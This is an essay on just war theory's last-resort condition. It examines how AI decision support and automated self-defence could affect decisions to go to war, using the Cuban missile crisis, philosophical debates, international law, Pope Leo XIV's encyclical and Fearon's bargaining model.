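# War as a last resort when AI systems shape the decision to fight

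## Decisions to use force and where AI enters them

Last resort is one of the conditions for going to war in just war theory, a long tradition of thought about the ethics of war. A state meets it only if no peaceful alternative has a reasonable chance of achieving its just aim. To judge that, a government has to find out what is happening, identify the alternatives and usually try some of them, which takes people and time. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, and some defensive systems could in principle respond to an attack without a new human decision. It therefore matters how governments decide to fight and which parts of that process AI could speed up or remove.

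### The steps of a decision: Cuba, 1962

A decision to use force normally passes through seven steps: a warning, an intelligence assessment, legal advice, the drawing up of options, consultation with allies or institutions, contact with the adversary, and the order. The Cuban missile crisis included all seven steps and is unusually well documented.

On 5 October 1962, John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, predicted that the Soviet military build-up in Cuba would end with medium-range ballistic missiles on the island. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, doubted that Moscow would be so brazen. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, an official US digest of the documents, Kennedy approved a flight by a U-2 spy plane, which photographed the missile sites on 14 October. He first met his advisers to discuss the missiles late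 in the morning of 16 October.

Analysts kept assessing the missiles well after the photographs arrived. By 18 October the CIA had reported that the mobile medium-range missiles were already operational and that fixed intermediate-range missiles near Havana would be ready by December. It drew on further U-2 flights and its best Soviet source, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky.

*Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), on the site Teaching American History, is a first-hand account by Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, of the legal advice and options discussed at a long meeting on 19 October. Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, thought self-defence would justify American action. Meeker, who was more careful, said that even a naval quarantine would be a use of force and that nobody had suffered an "armed attack", one of the few situations in which the United Nations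 Charter allows force. He thought a vote of the American republics under the Rio Treaty, their regional defence pact, would provide a better legal basis. The vote needed a two-thirds majority, and a colleague thought 14 votes were available at once and 17 or more within a day.

Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, saw three options: do nothing, which he called unthinkable; bomb the missile sites; or blockade the island. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was now or never for an air strike, because the missiles would be operational within days. The CIA had reported the day before that some already were. Secretary of State Dean Rusk then split the group in two, one half to plan the blockade and the other the strike, and in the afternoon each half criticised the other's plan. During that discussion the defence officials, especially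 Secretary McNamara, came to think that a strike could still follow if a blockade failed. Robert Kennedy took particular note of this, and by the end of the day he firmly favoured the blockade as a first step.

That shift matters for last resort because once the advisers believed that a blockade would not rule out a later air strike, they lost much of the argument for starting with the strike. On 16 October they had talked almost entirely about military action. The president settled on the blockade only on the 20th, and preparations for an air strike continued as a precaution.

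The administration then consulted the Organization of American States. The Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* explains that the administration called the measure a "quarantine" because a blockade assumed a state of war, and that the word also helped to win the organization's support. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, the organization met in emergency session on the morning of 23 October to consider a resolution authorising its members to impose the quarantine by force.

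The administration also kept in contact with the Soviet government. Kennedy sent a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 22 October, an hour before announcing the quarantine in a televised address, and the next evening Robert Kennedy opened an informal channel to the Soviet ambassador. The quarantine took effect on 24 October. One adviser, Llewellyn Thompson, had asked for 24 hours between announcement and enforcement so that Moscow could get instructions to its ship captains. On 26 October Kennedy told his advisers that only an attack seemed likely to remove the missiles, but he then insisted on giving diplomacy a little more time. Two days later, Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the missiles.

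The Cuban missile crisis was unusual in that the White House and the Kremlin ran it with little input from the bureaucracies that usually take part in foreign policy. In a more typical crisis, those bureaucracies would do more of the work of assessing the situation and drafting options, and they now have most of the military AI tools.

### The conditions for a just war

Just war theory takes a middle path between realists, some of whom deny that morality applies to war at all, and pacifists, who hold that nothing could justify its horrors. It separates the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from conduct during the war (*jus in bello*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives the six usual conditions of *jus ad bellum*:

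- Just cause: the war is meant to prevent a wrong of the kind that can justify fighting, such as an attack on the country.
- Legitimate authority: the body that wages the war is entitled to do so.
- Right intention: that body means to achieve the just cause and is not using it as an excuse.
- Reasonable prospects of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aims.
- Proportionality: the good the war achieves outweighs the harm it causes, once both have their proper moral weight.
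- Last resort: there is no less harmful way to achieve the just cause.

The principle of last resort requires a government to avoid war while a peaceful alternative has a reasonable chance of achieving the same just aim, though philosophers disagree about how strictly to interpret the principle.

Leaders have to apply these conditions before they know the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgements of proportionality and necessity therefore have to allow for uncertainty by considering how likely the threat is to come about, how likely each option is to avert it, and how much harm each option would do. In 1962 the strike's supporters and opponents had the same photographs but differed over estimates, such as how soon the missiles would work and whether a blockade would get them out. A bad enough estimate can make a needless war look like the only course left.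 Estimates like these are predictions, and governments hope to use AI to make predictions from large amounts of data.

### Two routes into the decision

A resort-to-force decision is a state's decision on whether and when to begin using armed force. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, describes two ways existing AI systems could enter such a decision.

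One way AI can enter the decision to use force is through automated self-defence, in which a state lets a system detect an attack and respond with force or a cyber operation without asking anyone at the time. Examples would be automatic retaliation against a cyber attack, or an encounter between two states' autonomous underwater vehicles that escalates. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has imagined such an encounter in which a vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a warning. Automated self-defence skips the steps that came between the warning and the order in 1962. Officials can consider law and proportionality beforehand, when they decide what the system may do, but during an attack nobody takes advice on the specific case, looks for a milder option or contacts the other side.

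The other route is decision support, in which software gives officials assessments, predictions or recommended actions but leaves the final choice to them. All seven steps can stay in place, with AI used in any of them, and the result might be better than what officials would achieve unaided. In a policy brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes use the Cuban crisis as a thought experiment and argue that AI analysis could help leaders see when an adversary is acting out of fear. They add that it cannot replace the trust built through face-to-face dealings.

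In January 2026 Erskine and Miller still described the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war as speculative, though they thought it was coming soon. That spring, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. According to the Slovenian news site 24ur.com (2026), which relayed CNN's account, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reports on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, the kind that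 officers trust, and sent it out. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) reports that aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked harder at the underlying information and called the operation off.

The story rests on unnamed sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. Still, the error entered at the second step, intelligence assessment, and people at the later steps relied on the report as they would have on any other. Someone caught the error very late, through the ordinary check of going back to the evidence.

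### Deciding to fight and choosing targets

Most public argument about military AI is about whom or what to attack once a war is under way, rather than whether to start one. It covers autonomous weapons and the software that Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets. International humanitarian law, the legal counterpart of *jus in bello*, governs those choices, while the UN Charter's ban on force and its exceptions govern the decision to start fighting.

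The same software can serve both. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, cites BBC reporting on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence. Data from Maven went to Anthropic's language model, Claude, and to other models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. One system could therefore produce both a targeting list and a briefing on a foreign government's intentions. The case of the Chinese ship also falls between the categories, because the United States was already fighting Iran but was not at war with China, and an armed boarding could have started a second conflict.

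Current models can take over substantial parts of staff work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported in November 2026 that an AI agent built with soldiers of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. It has since stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over safeguards, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, but it continues to work with other suppliers.

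### Escalation, and people in the loop

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Writers on strategy often picture it as a ladder, with diplomatic protest near the bottom and nuclear war at the top. In 1962 a move from quarantine to air strike to invasion would have raised the intensity. Kennedy also worried about scope, because he expected the Soviet Union to answer whatever he did in Cuba with a blockade of Berlin. States sometimes escalate on purpose, to show resolve, but they can also do so unintentionally, when each side reads the other's precaution as preparation for an attack. Rusk had unintended escalation in mind on 19 October. He wanted an action followed by a pause, so that the great powers could step back and not be "drawn inexorably from one action to another".

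How much chance people have to pause before a machine acts depends on their role in its operation. Suppose a system detects a cyber attack and prepares a counter-attack. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot launch the counter-attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it launches the counter-attack unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, it launches the counter-attack and nobody can intervene. If the officer on duty hesitates or is asleep, the counter-attack goes ahead in the second and third arrangements but not in the first.

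The terms describe who has to act, but not what that person knows or whether he or she could realistically refuse. In the case of the Chinese ship, people were involved at every stage, from the analyst who sent the report to the boarding party, and the operation still nearly went ahead. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders who formally decide may endorse outputs they can neither understand nor check, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement.

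### How a nuclear decision reaches a leader

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missiles. Officers at the warning centres judge whether the signals are real. If they think so, they bring the president into an emergency conference with senior commanders, who describe the attack and the responses already planned for it. A military aide who stays near the president carries those plans in a briefcase. The president may choose one of them or hold back. If the president orders an attack, a code confirms his or her identity, and the military command centre sends an encrypted order to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos. The president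 has sole authority to give that order, so nobody else has to agree to it. This procedure leaves much less time for the middle steps than there was in the Cuban crisis. Military lawyers and planners have done most of their work years earlier, and consultation or a call to the adversary happens only if there is time.

The early part of this chain has failed before. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026). None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert.

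AI could enter this chain by either of the two routes. Very few people want the first, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, and several nuclear powers have promised to keep the decision in human hands. The second is much more likely. In another brief that Erskine collected, Benjamin Zala singles out early-warning assessments as a place where AI could mislead decision-makers, and he recommends strict limits on the uses of AI-assisted warning data. Leaders may also receive advice from more than one AI system. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, which do not always cooperate, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to build their own AI tools. A president could then face contradictory assessments during a crisis. It might be worse if several assessments agreed only because they all relied on the same mistaken source.

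## What the last-resort requirement demands

Few philosophers of war reject last resort outright. They disagree much more about what a government must have done before it can claim to have met the requirement. Suzanne Uniacke, a philosopher who has also written on self-defence, argues in *The Condition of Last Resort* (2018) that whether the condition is defensible depends on how one interprets it and on its moral rationale. There are three main readings:

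- Exhaustion: the government must have tried every peaceful alternative.
- Reasonable chance: it must have tried, for a reasonable time, every peaceful alternative with a reasonable chance of achieving the just aim.
- Least harm: war must be the least harmful option that would achieve the aim, whether or not the government has tried the others first.

How we interpret the last-resort requirement can change the verdict on a real case. In 1962 Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev about the missiles in Cuba only an hour before announcing the quarantine, which his State Department lawyer regarded as a use of force. If a government must exhaust every alternative first, Kennedy acted too early. Someone who thinks the requirement is to choose the least harmful option could answer that an earlier private warning would have given Moscow time to finish the missile sites.

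### Why exhaustion would rule out all war

The most literal reading, that a government must exhaust every alternative before going to war, is also the easiest to refute. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a government can never know it has reached the last alternative, because "there is always something else to do" (quoted in Eamon Aloyo, *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, 2015). It could send another envoy or give the sanctions another month. A rule that permits war only after the final alternative therefore never permits it, which turns just war theory into pacifism.

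Aloyo argues that a government could not exhaust the alternatives to war quickly, for example by opening talks and imposing full sanctions on the same day, because most alternatives need time to work. A requirement to exhaust them would also oblige a government to try measures it has good reason to think hopeless. His example is Syria, where sanctions alone were unlikely to end the civil war or the regime's atrocities in the short or medium term, and people could die while governments waited for them to work.

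The usual definition of last resort avoids these problems because it covers only alternatives with a reasonable chance of success. Walzer's objection does not apply to it, since a government can exhaust its promising options even if there is always something else it could try. But the definition does not specify what chance of success or length of time is reasonable, or what counts as achieving the same aim.

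Whether war is a last resort depends partly on what it is meant to achieve. Before the Gulf War of 1991, some governments tried to negotiate Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait. The philosopher Thomas Hurka recalls in *Proportionality and Necessity* that any such deal would clearly have involved concessions to Iraq, for example over disputed islands, and that the United States and its closest allies objected that there must be "no rewards for aggression". Talks might have got Iraq out of Kuwait, but a deal with concessions could not also have deterred future aggressors. Hurka accepts deterrence as a legitimate aim, though only for a state that already has an independent just cause, such as resisting an invasion. Even with that limit, a government that keeps adding aims can make almost any negotiation look inadequate.

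### A worked example

Suppose a state has a just cause and would certainly achieve its aim by war. Fighting now would kill 10,000 people. If the state waits, the adversary will use the time to prepare, and the war will kill 11,000. Talks would kill no one and have a 30 per cent chance of success. Sanctions would kill 6,000 people by cutting off food and medicine, and have a 50 per cent chance of success. If the measure it chooses fails, the state fights the later war. The expected deaths from either measure are therefore the deaths it causes plus 11,000 multiplied by its chance of failure.

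| Course of action | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| War now | none needed | 10,000 |
| Talks, then war if they fail | 0.7 × 11,000 | 7,700 |
| Sanctions, then war if they fail | 6,000 + 0.5 × 11,000 | 11,500 |
| Talks, then sanctions, then war | 0.7 × (6,000 + 0.5 × 11,000) | 8,050 |

The bottom row assumes that a second delay does not make the war any worse.

The exhaustion reading requires the state to try both talks and sanctions. The least-harm reading requires only the talks, because once they have failed, going to war would cause 11,000 deaths and trying sanctions first would cause an expected 11,500. The reasonable-chance reading gives no answer until someone sets a threshold. If the threshold is 25 per cent, the state must try both. If it is 40 per cent, the state must impose sanctions but may skip the talks. Sanctions without talks is the deadliest course in the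 table, but this reading permits it because the threshold takes no account of the deaths each measure would cause.

Exhaustion does better in this example than its reputation suggests. It leads to 350 more expected deaths than talks followed by war but 1,950 fewer than fighting at once, so a government makes a smaller mistake here by requiring too much diplomacy than by requiring none.

Talks are also worth trying at quite poor odds. Waiting would raise the war's death toll by 1,000, to 11,000, so any chance of success above one in eleven justifies the delay. But if the adversary could use the time to push the later war's toll above about 14,300 deaths, fighting at once would be less harmful than talking first. The case against sanctions is even more fragile, because if officials put their chance of success at 55 per cent instead of 50, sanctions become worth trying after the talks fail.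 It is hard to imagine a government knowing such a probability to within five points.

### Aloyo's case for dropping the requirement

Aloyo wants just war theorists to drop last resort altogether. He thinks it rests on a mistaken moral distinction between violent and non-violent policies. He defines violence as the direct use of physical force against another person's body. He thinks violence is usually worse than the alternatives, and that people wrongly infer that it always is. In his view, the morally relevant factors are how severe the harms are, how many innocent people suffer them, and how far those harmed have made themselves liable to defensive force, as hostage-takers do.

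In Aloyo's main thought experiment, a country with a just cause can choose war or sanctions. Both are equally likely to succeed, but the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. The exhaustion and reasonable-chance versions of last resort both require the sanctions. So does another version, which treats war as strictly necessary only when no peaceful means is workable. Aloyo finds it absurd that a moral rule should require a government to kill more innocent people than it needs to.

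Sanctions can do this much damage in practice. Aloyo cites the United Nations sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which by one researcher's estimate killed a great number of Iraqis, many of them children. He notes that others dispute the high figures, and he does not claim that war would have been better. He also cites Susan Allen and David Lektzian, who found in a statistical comparison that major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy more than twice as much as major military conflicts did.

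Talks can also do harm if people are dying while they go on. Aloyo imagines that, early in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, negotiators had a reasonable chance of ending the killing but needed two weeks. An armed intervention would have killed half as many people as would die during the talks, and fewer than half of those it killed would have been innocent. In that case, a rule that required waiting for the negotiators would have let many innocent people die.

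The Rwandan case is less decisive than the sanctions case. A state causes deaths whether it imposes sanctions or goes to war, but if it negotiates during a genocide, the killers cause the deaths. Hurka thinks that just war theory gives more weight to the harm an act directly causes than to the good it does, so a state may need to save considerably more innocent people than it kills. Lucas (2025) reports in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza* that the philosopher Jeff McMahan has suggested a rough minimum of five people saved for each one killed. Even if the intervention stopped the genocide at once, Aloyo's assumptions guarantee a ratio of only about four to one. Most people would still want to intervene, but they could not justify it simply by comparing the numbers of deaths.

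The sanctions example refutes the reasonable-chance reading, at least where a peaceful measure would itself kill many people. But it is consistent with the least-harm reading, under which war is the better choice in that example, as Aloyo also concludes. Henry Shue adopts the least-harm reading in *Last Resort and Proportionality*, where he defines last resort as the requirement that military action be the least evil means of resisting the wrong. Aloyo objects that this version is superfluous.

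### Whether proportionality already covers it

Aloyo bases the charge of redundancy on an earlier paper in which Hurka gave proportionality two parts. The expected benefits of a war must outweigh its harms, and if several options pass that test, the government must choose the least harmful. The second part already forbids unnecessary harm, so a separate rule of last resort would add nothing. Aloyo prefers to compare the options under proportionality, partly because theorists already use that condition to distinguish innocent people from those liable to attack, and partly because a least-harm test does not require war to come last.

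Uwe Steinhoff reached a similar view in *The Ethics of War and the Force of Law*. He reduced the conditions for going to war to just cause, right intention and proportionality, and treated last resort as a label for considerations about alternatives. On his account, a means that is too unreliable is disproportionate for that reason. Steinhoff (2023) later replied to critics of this and other parts of the book.

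In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka keeps the two conditions separate, although he derives one from the other. Judging proportionality requires comparing the war's benefits and harms, while judging last resort requires making the same comparison for each alternative and asking whether war has the best balance. A war can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that the war in the worked example would save 50,000 people and cause 10,000 deaths. It might well be proportionate, but it would not be a last resort, because the state could try talks first, fight if they failed, and save the same people with 7,700 expected deaths.

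Uniacke makes the fullest case against Steinhoff's merger of necessity and proportionality, using an example about children suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car. A passer-by could break the window with someone's valuable antique war club. Damaging the club to save the children is clearly proportionate, but if a brick at hand would work equally well, using the club is unnecessary. The passer-by judges proportionality by comparing the damage with the children's plight, and necessity by comparing the club with the brick. If Steinhoff replied that using the club would also be disproportionate because the brick is worth less, Uniacke thinks he would be switching comparisons midway through his argument.

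An act can also be necessary but disproportionate. In the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. Uniacke explains that the jury accepted that the sailors would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court rejected the claim that the killing was the lesser evil.

Uniacke is right that whether a war is necessary and whether it is proportionate are different questions. Whether they need separate conditions depends on how broadly one defines proportionality. If it requires comparing the war with every alternative, as in Hurka's earlier paper, Aloyo and Steinhoff can drop last resort without changing what any government may do. If it requires comparing the war only with doing nothing, dropping last resort would permit needless wars. None of this supports the exhaustion or reasonable-chance versions of last resort, since Uniacke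 defends a requirement to avoid unnecessary harm, not a duty to try alternatives in order.

Keeping the last-resort condition separate from proportionality also has a practical benefit. If a minister has to name the alternatives to war and explain why each would fail, critics can check those explanations, whereas a claim that the war is proportionate on balance is much harder to test. Hurka recalls that many opponents of the 2003 Iraq War argued that United Nations inspectors could eliminate any weapons of mass destruction as well as war could. They could make that objection without estimating the war's total harms and benefits.

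### Who has to prove what

John Lango (2014), in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, defends a version of last resort that Aloyo later classed with the least-harm reading. Unlike a simple count of expected deaths, Lango's version includes a presumption in favour of peace. It forbids a government to use military action for a goal that it could reasonably pursue by non-military means. Officials must assume that a peaceful alternative is reasonable until they have proved otherwise, with clear and convincing evidence and in enough detail to show what the alternative would involve.

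Leaders can rule out an alternative to war by showing that it would not achieve the goal, that its harms would outweigh its benefits, or that it would be "substantially more awful" than fighting. Lango adds the last two because he recognises, like Aloyo, that sanctions can be worse than a limited use of force.

The word "substantially" changes the verdict in the worked example. After the talks fail, sanctions have an even chance of working, so nobody can prove that they would fail. They lead to about 5 per cent more expected deaths than immediate war, which is hardly "substantially" worse. If the sanctions are proportionate to the goal, Lango's principle requires the state to try them, whereas a strict count of lives would let it fight, so Aloyo's charge of redundancy does not quite fit this version. The presumption adds 500 expected deaths at that stage, but it protects against governments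 that bias their estimates towards the war they already want. Lango did concede, in a passage Aloyo quotes, that a sufficiently complex principle of proportionality could replace last resort.

Lango applies the principle to Darfur, the region of western Sudan where war broke out in 2003. He imagines a debate in the UN Security Council at two dates. In March 2004, supporters and opponents of intervention agree that nobody can yet prove that talks would fail or be substantially worse than intervention. By April 2005, the talks have stalled, and the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, estimates that 10,000 or more people may be dying each month. Supporters still cannot prove that talks will fail, but they can now argue that relying on talks alone would be much worse than a limited intervention. In the imagined debate, the two sides settle on a no-fly zone while negotiations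 continue.

That compromise reflects another of Lango's claims, that last resort still applies after the fighting starts. At each critical point a government must ask again whether it could now reach its goal by negotiating. Unless it can prove that it could not, it must stop fighting, even if it is close to winning. Lango also argues, against McMahan, that even a state with no just cause should have to try peaceful means. McMahan holds that a just cause has to come first, because being necessary for some other purpose does not justify a war. Lango believes that China has no just cause for attacking Taiwan, but he still wants it to be bound to negotiate first, since long negotiations might prevent the war. McMahan is right that such a war would remain unjust however long the talks had lasted, but Lango's rule could still save lives by delaying it.

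Any version of the least-harm requirement relies on predictions about actions nobody has taken. Lucas raises this difficulty in a reply to McMahan, who argued in 2024 that Israel's campaign in Gaza was disproportionate and unnecessary. Lucas objects that McMahan judges in retrospect whether the war was the least harmful option and relies on conjecture about what Israel should have done instead. Nearly all wars, Lucas argues, would fail that standard. The objection has force against a test that uses hindsight, but much less against one based on what a government had good reason to believe when it decided.

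The least-harm reading is weakest where it relies on predictions, because it allows a government to skip talks that it merely expects to fail, and software could produce many such forecasts. Lango points out that during a war, negotiating is sometimes the best way to find out whether negotiation would work.

### Imminence, pre-emption and prevention

An attack is imminent if it is about to happen. Much of the moral importance of imminence comes from necessity. The threatened state usually has time to try something other than force if an attack is months away, but not if the missiles are about to launch.

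A pre-emptive war is a first strike against an imminent attack, while a preventive war is a first strike against a danger that may develop later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 was preventive, and the Security Council condemned it. An American air strike on Cuba in October 1962 would also have been preventive, since nobody believed that the Soviet Union was about to fire the missiles it had placed there.

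Hurka writes that, on most versions of just war theory, a state may not attack another merely because it has weapons it is likely to use aggressively one day. Once the other state has committed aggression, disarming it can become a legitimate further aim of the war. Supporters of preventive war usually argue, as in the worked example, that war now will kill fewer people than war later. But the example assumes that war will certainly follow if the talks fail. In a preventive case it may never come, because the hostile government could fall, lose interest or be deterred. Arguments for striking early tend to leave out this chance that waiting will succeed.

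Force can be necessary before an attack is imminent. A prisoner whose captor plans to kill him next week may have his only chance of escape today. Likewise, a state's last chance to stop an attack may come well before the attack is imminent. If the only test were which option does the least harm, the state could be right to act then. A strict rule of imminence would forbid it, to prevent the many wars that governments would start by claiming to be in that position.

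### The legal counterparts

Several rules of international law have an effect similar to a last-resort requirement, although no article is headed "last resort". Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 33 requires the parties to a dangerous dispute to seek a solution "first of all" by peaceful means, including negotiation, mediation, arbitration and judicial settlement. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.

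The Security Council can also authorise force. Under Article 41 of the Charter it can impose measures such as economic sanctions, and under Article 42 it can turn to military action if it considers that those measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be" mean that the Council does not have to exhaust non-military measures first if it expects them to fail. A UN high-level panel proposed a similar test in 2004, in a passage that Lango quotes. The Council would ask whether it had "explored" every non-military option and had reasonable grounds for believing that they would not succeed.

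The requirement that self-defence be necessary comes from customary law, the rules that states accept through long practice, rather than from the text of Article 51. Lawyers usually trace it to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it in December 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Read literally, this standard rules out preventive war. Governments and lawyers still disagree about whether Article 51 permits even a pre-emptive strike, because the article refers to an attack that "occurs".

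A state's failure to try diplomacy, even a step as easy as making a complaint, can count against it in court. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States said that Iran had used the platforms for military purposes. The court found that the attacks were not necessary for self-defence, partly because there was no evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about military activity there.

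Legal necessity is narrower than last resort, because a state whose territory is under attack does not have to negotiate with the invader before firing back. The necessity requirement matters most when an attack has ended or has not yet begun, which is also when governments are most tempted to interpret it loosely. The chapter *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* traces how governments have stretched these conditions to justify recent wars, and challenges the idea that a state defending itself is like a person doing so.

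### Pope Leo XIV and the critics of "outdated"

The most prominent recent challenge to just war theory came from the Catholic Church, which did more than any other institution to develop it. Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). It concerns protecting the human person in the age of AI. In paragraph 192, Leo called just war theory "now outdated" and complained that people had too often used it to defend every kind of war, though he made an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He also wrote that humanity has better ways to resolve conflicts, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness, and elsewhere he warned that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible".

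Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo begins to update 'just war' theory* (2026) called the passage a "seeming rejection" of the theory, though one in line with long-standing papal concerns. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* argued that there was no radical shift and that Leo had been heading this way since his election. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) described the passage as a clear departure from the tradition of St Augustine, and an ironic one because Leo belongs to the Augustinian order.

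Charles Stimson (2026) replied in *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, a lecture for the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, that the abuse of a doctrine does not refute it, just as counterfeiting is no reason to abolish money. He thought that lawyers, legislators and clergy should apply the criteria more strictly, and before leaders have chosen their policy. Stimson quoted the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which permits military defence only if all other means of ending the aggression have proved "impractical or ineffective". Like Article 42, that wording does not require a government to try every alternative first, because a government can show that a measure is impractical without trying it.

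His reply works if Leo meant that the theory is false because people have misused it, but it is weaker if Leo was talking about the theory's effects. A doctrine meant to restrain governments has a serious problem if they can nearly always convince themselves that they have satisfied it, and telling them to apply it more strictly may not help. Vague terms in the last-resort requirement, such as "reasonable chance" and "reasonable time", leave them room to do this.

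A third response is that Leo did not abandon the criteria. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* argues, in agreement with the Catholic philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser, that the encyclical itself uses just-war criteria to analyse new military technology. The exception for self-defence also supports this reading, since a state that claims the right in its strictest sense still has to show that nothing short of force would have stopped the attack. Leo's wording does more to weaken the case for wars fought for other reasons, such as an intervention to stop a genocide in another country, the kind of war Aloyo thought the last-resort requirement wrongly delayed.

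## What negotiation does in a crisis

In the worked example above, talks had an invented 30 per cent chance of preventing a war, but there is reason to think the real chance is seldom zero. War destroys lives and property that the two sides could have kept, so some settlement ought to leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) turned this idea into a simple model and asked why states so often fail to reach such a settlement.

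### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute some territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war harms A by a and B by b, both measured in shares of the territory, so a harm of 0.15 is as bad for A as losing 15 per cent of the land.

On average, A can expect p − a from a war and B can expect 1 − p − b. A settlement that gives A a share x leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the settlement to war if x is more than p − a, and B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, or equivalently, if x is less than p + b. Both states therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

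For example, let A's chance of winning be p = 0.60, and let the costs of fighting be a = 0.15 for A and b = 0.20 for B, as shares of the land's value. A expects 0.45 from fighting, so it will refuse anything less than 45 per cent of the land. B expects 0.20, so it would rather let A have up to 80 per cent than fight. If new weapons cut A's costs to 0.05, A expects 0.55 from fighting, and the range of splits that both sides would accept shrinks from 45–80 per cent for A to 55–80 per cent. A would have accepted an even split before, but now it would do better to fight.

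The range of possible deals has width a + b, so reducing the losses from war removes some deals, but others remain as long as fighting still causes some loss. These losses are measured relative to the stakes, so a state that cares more about the territory has a smaller a even if it expects the same casualties.

Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their territory, and that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over. He also sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Leaders who benefit in this way may treat the losses (a) as much smaller than they are for their country.

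The range depends on power rather than justice. If B has invaded land that belongs entirely to A, the best settlement for A in the example still gives it only 80 per cent of that land. The last-resort test is whether talks could achieve a just aim, and Fearon's result does not show that they could. It does undercut a common excuse for refusing to negotiate, that the two sides' interests are incompatible.

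### Why states miss the deal

One reason is that each government has private information about its own army and how much it is willing to suffer. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, while B puts A's chance at only 40 per cent. With the original costs, A will insist on at least 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.60, so no deal is acceptable to both. Rational governments would realise that they could not both be right, and could in principle share their information. Fearon argues that they do not because each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans.

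The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is one of his examples. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it.

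Fearon proves that, in his model, talk of this sort does not change the risk of war. State A decides how much territory to seize, and state B can announce beforehand what it would fight for. If A took less whenever B sounded tough, B would always sound tough, so A ignores the announcement. To convince A, B has to do something that a bluffer would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops or making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking. Those steps can themselves make war more likely.

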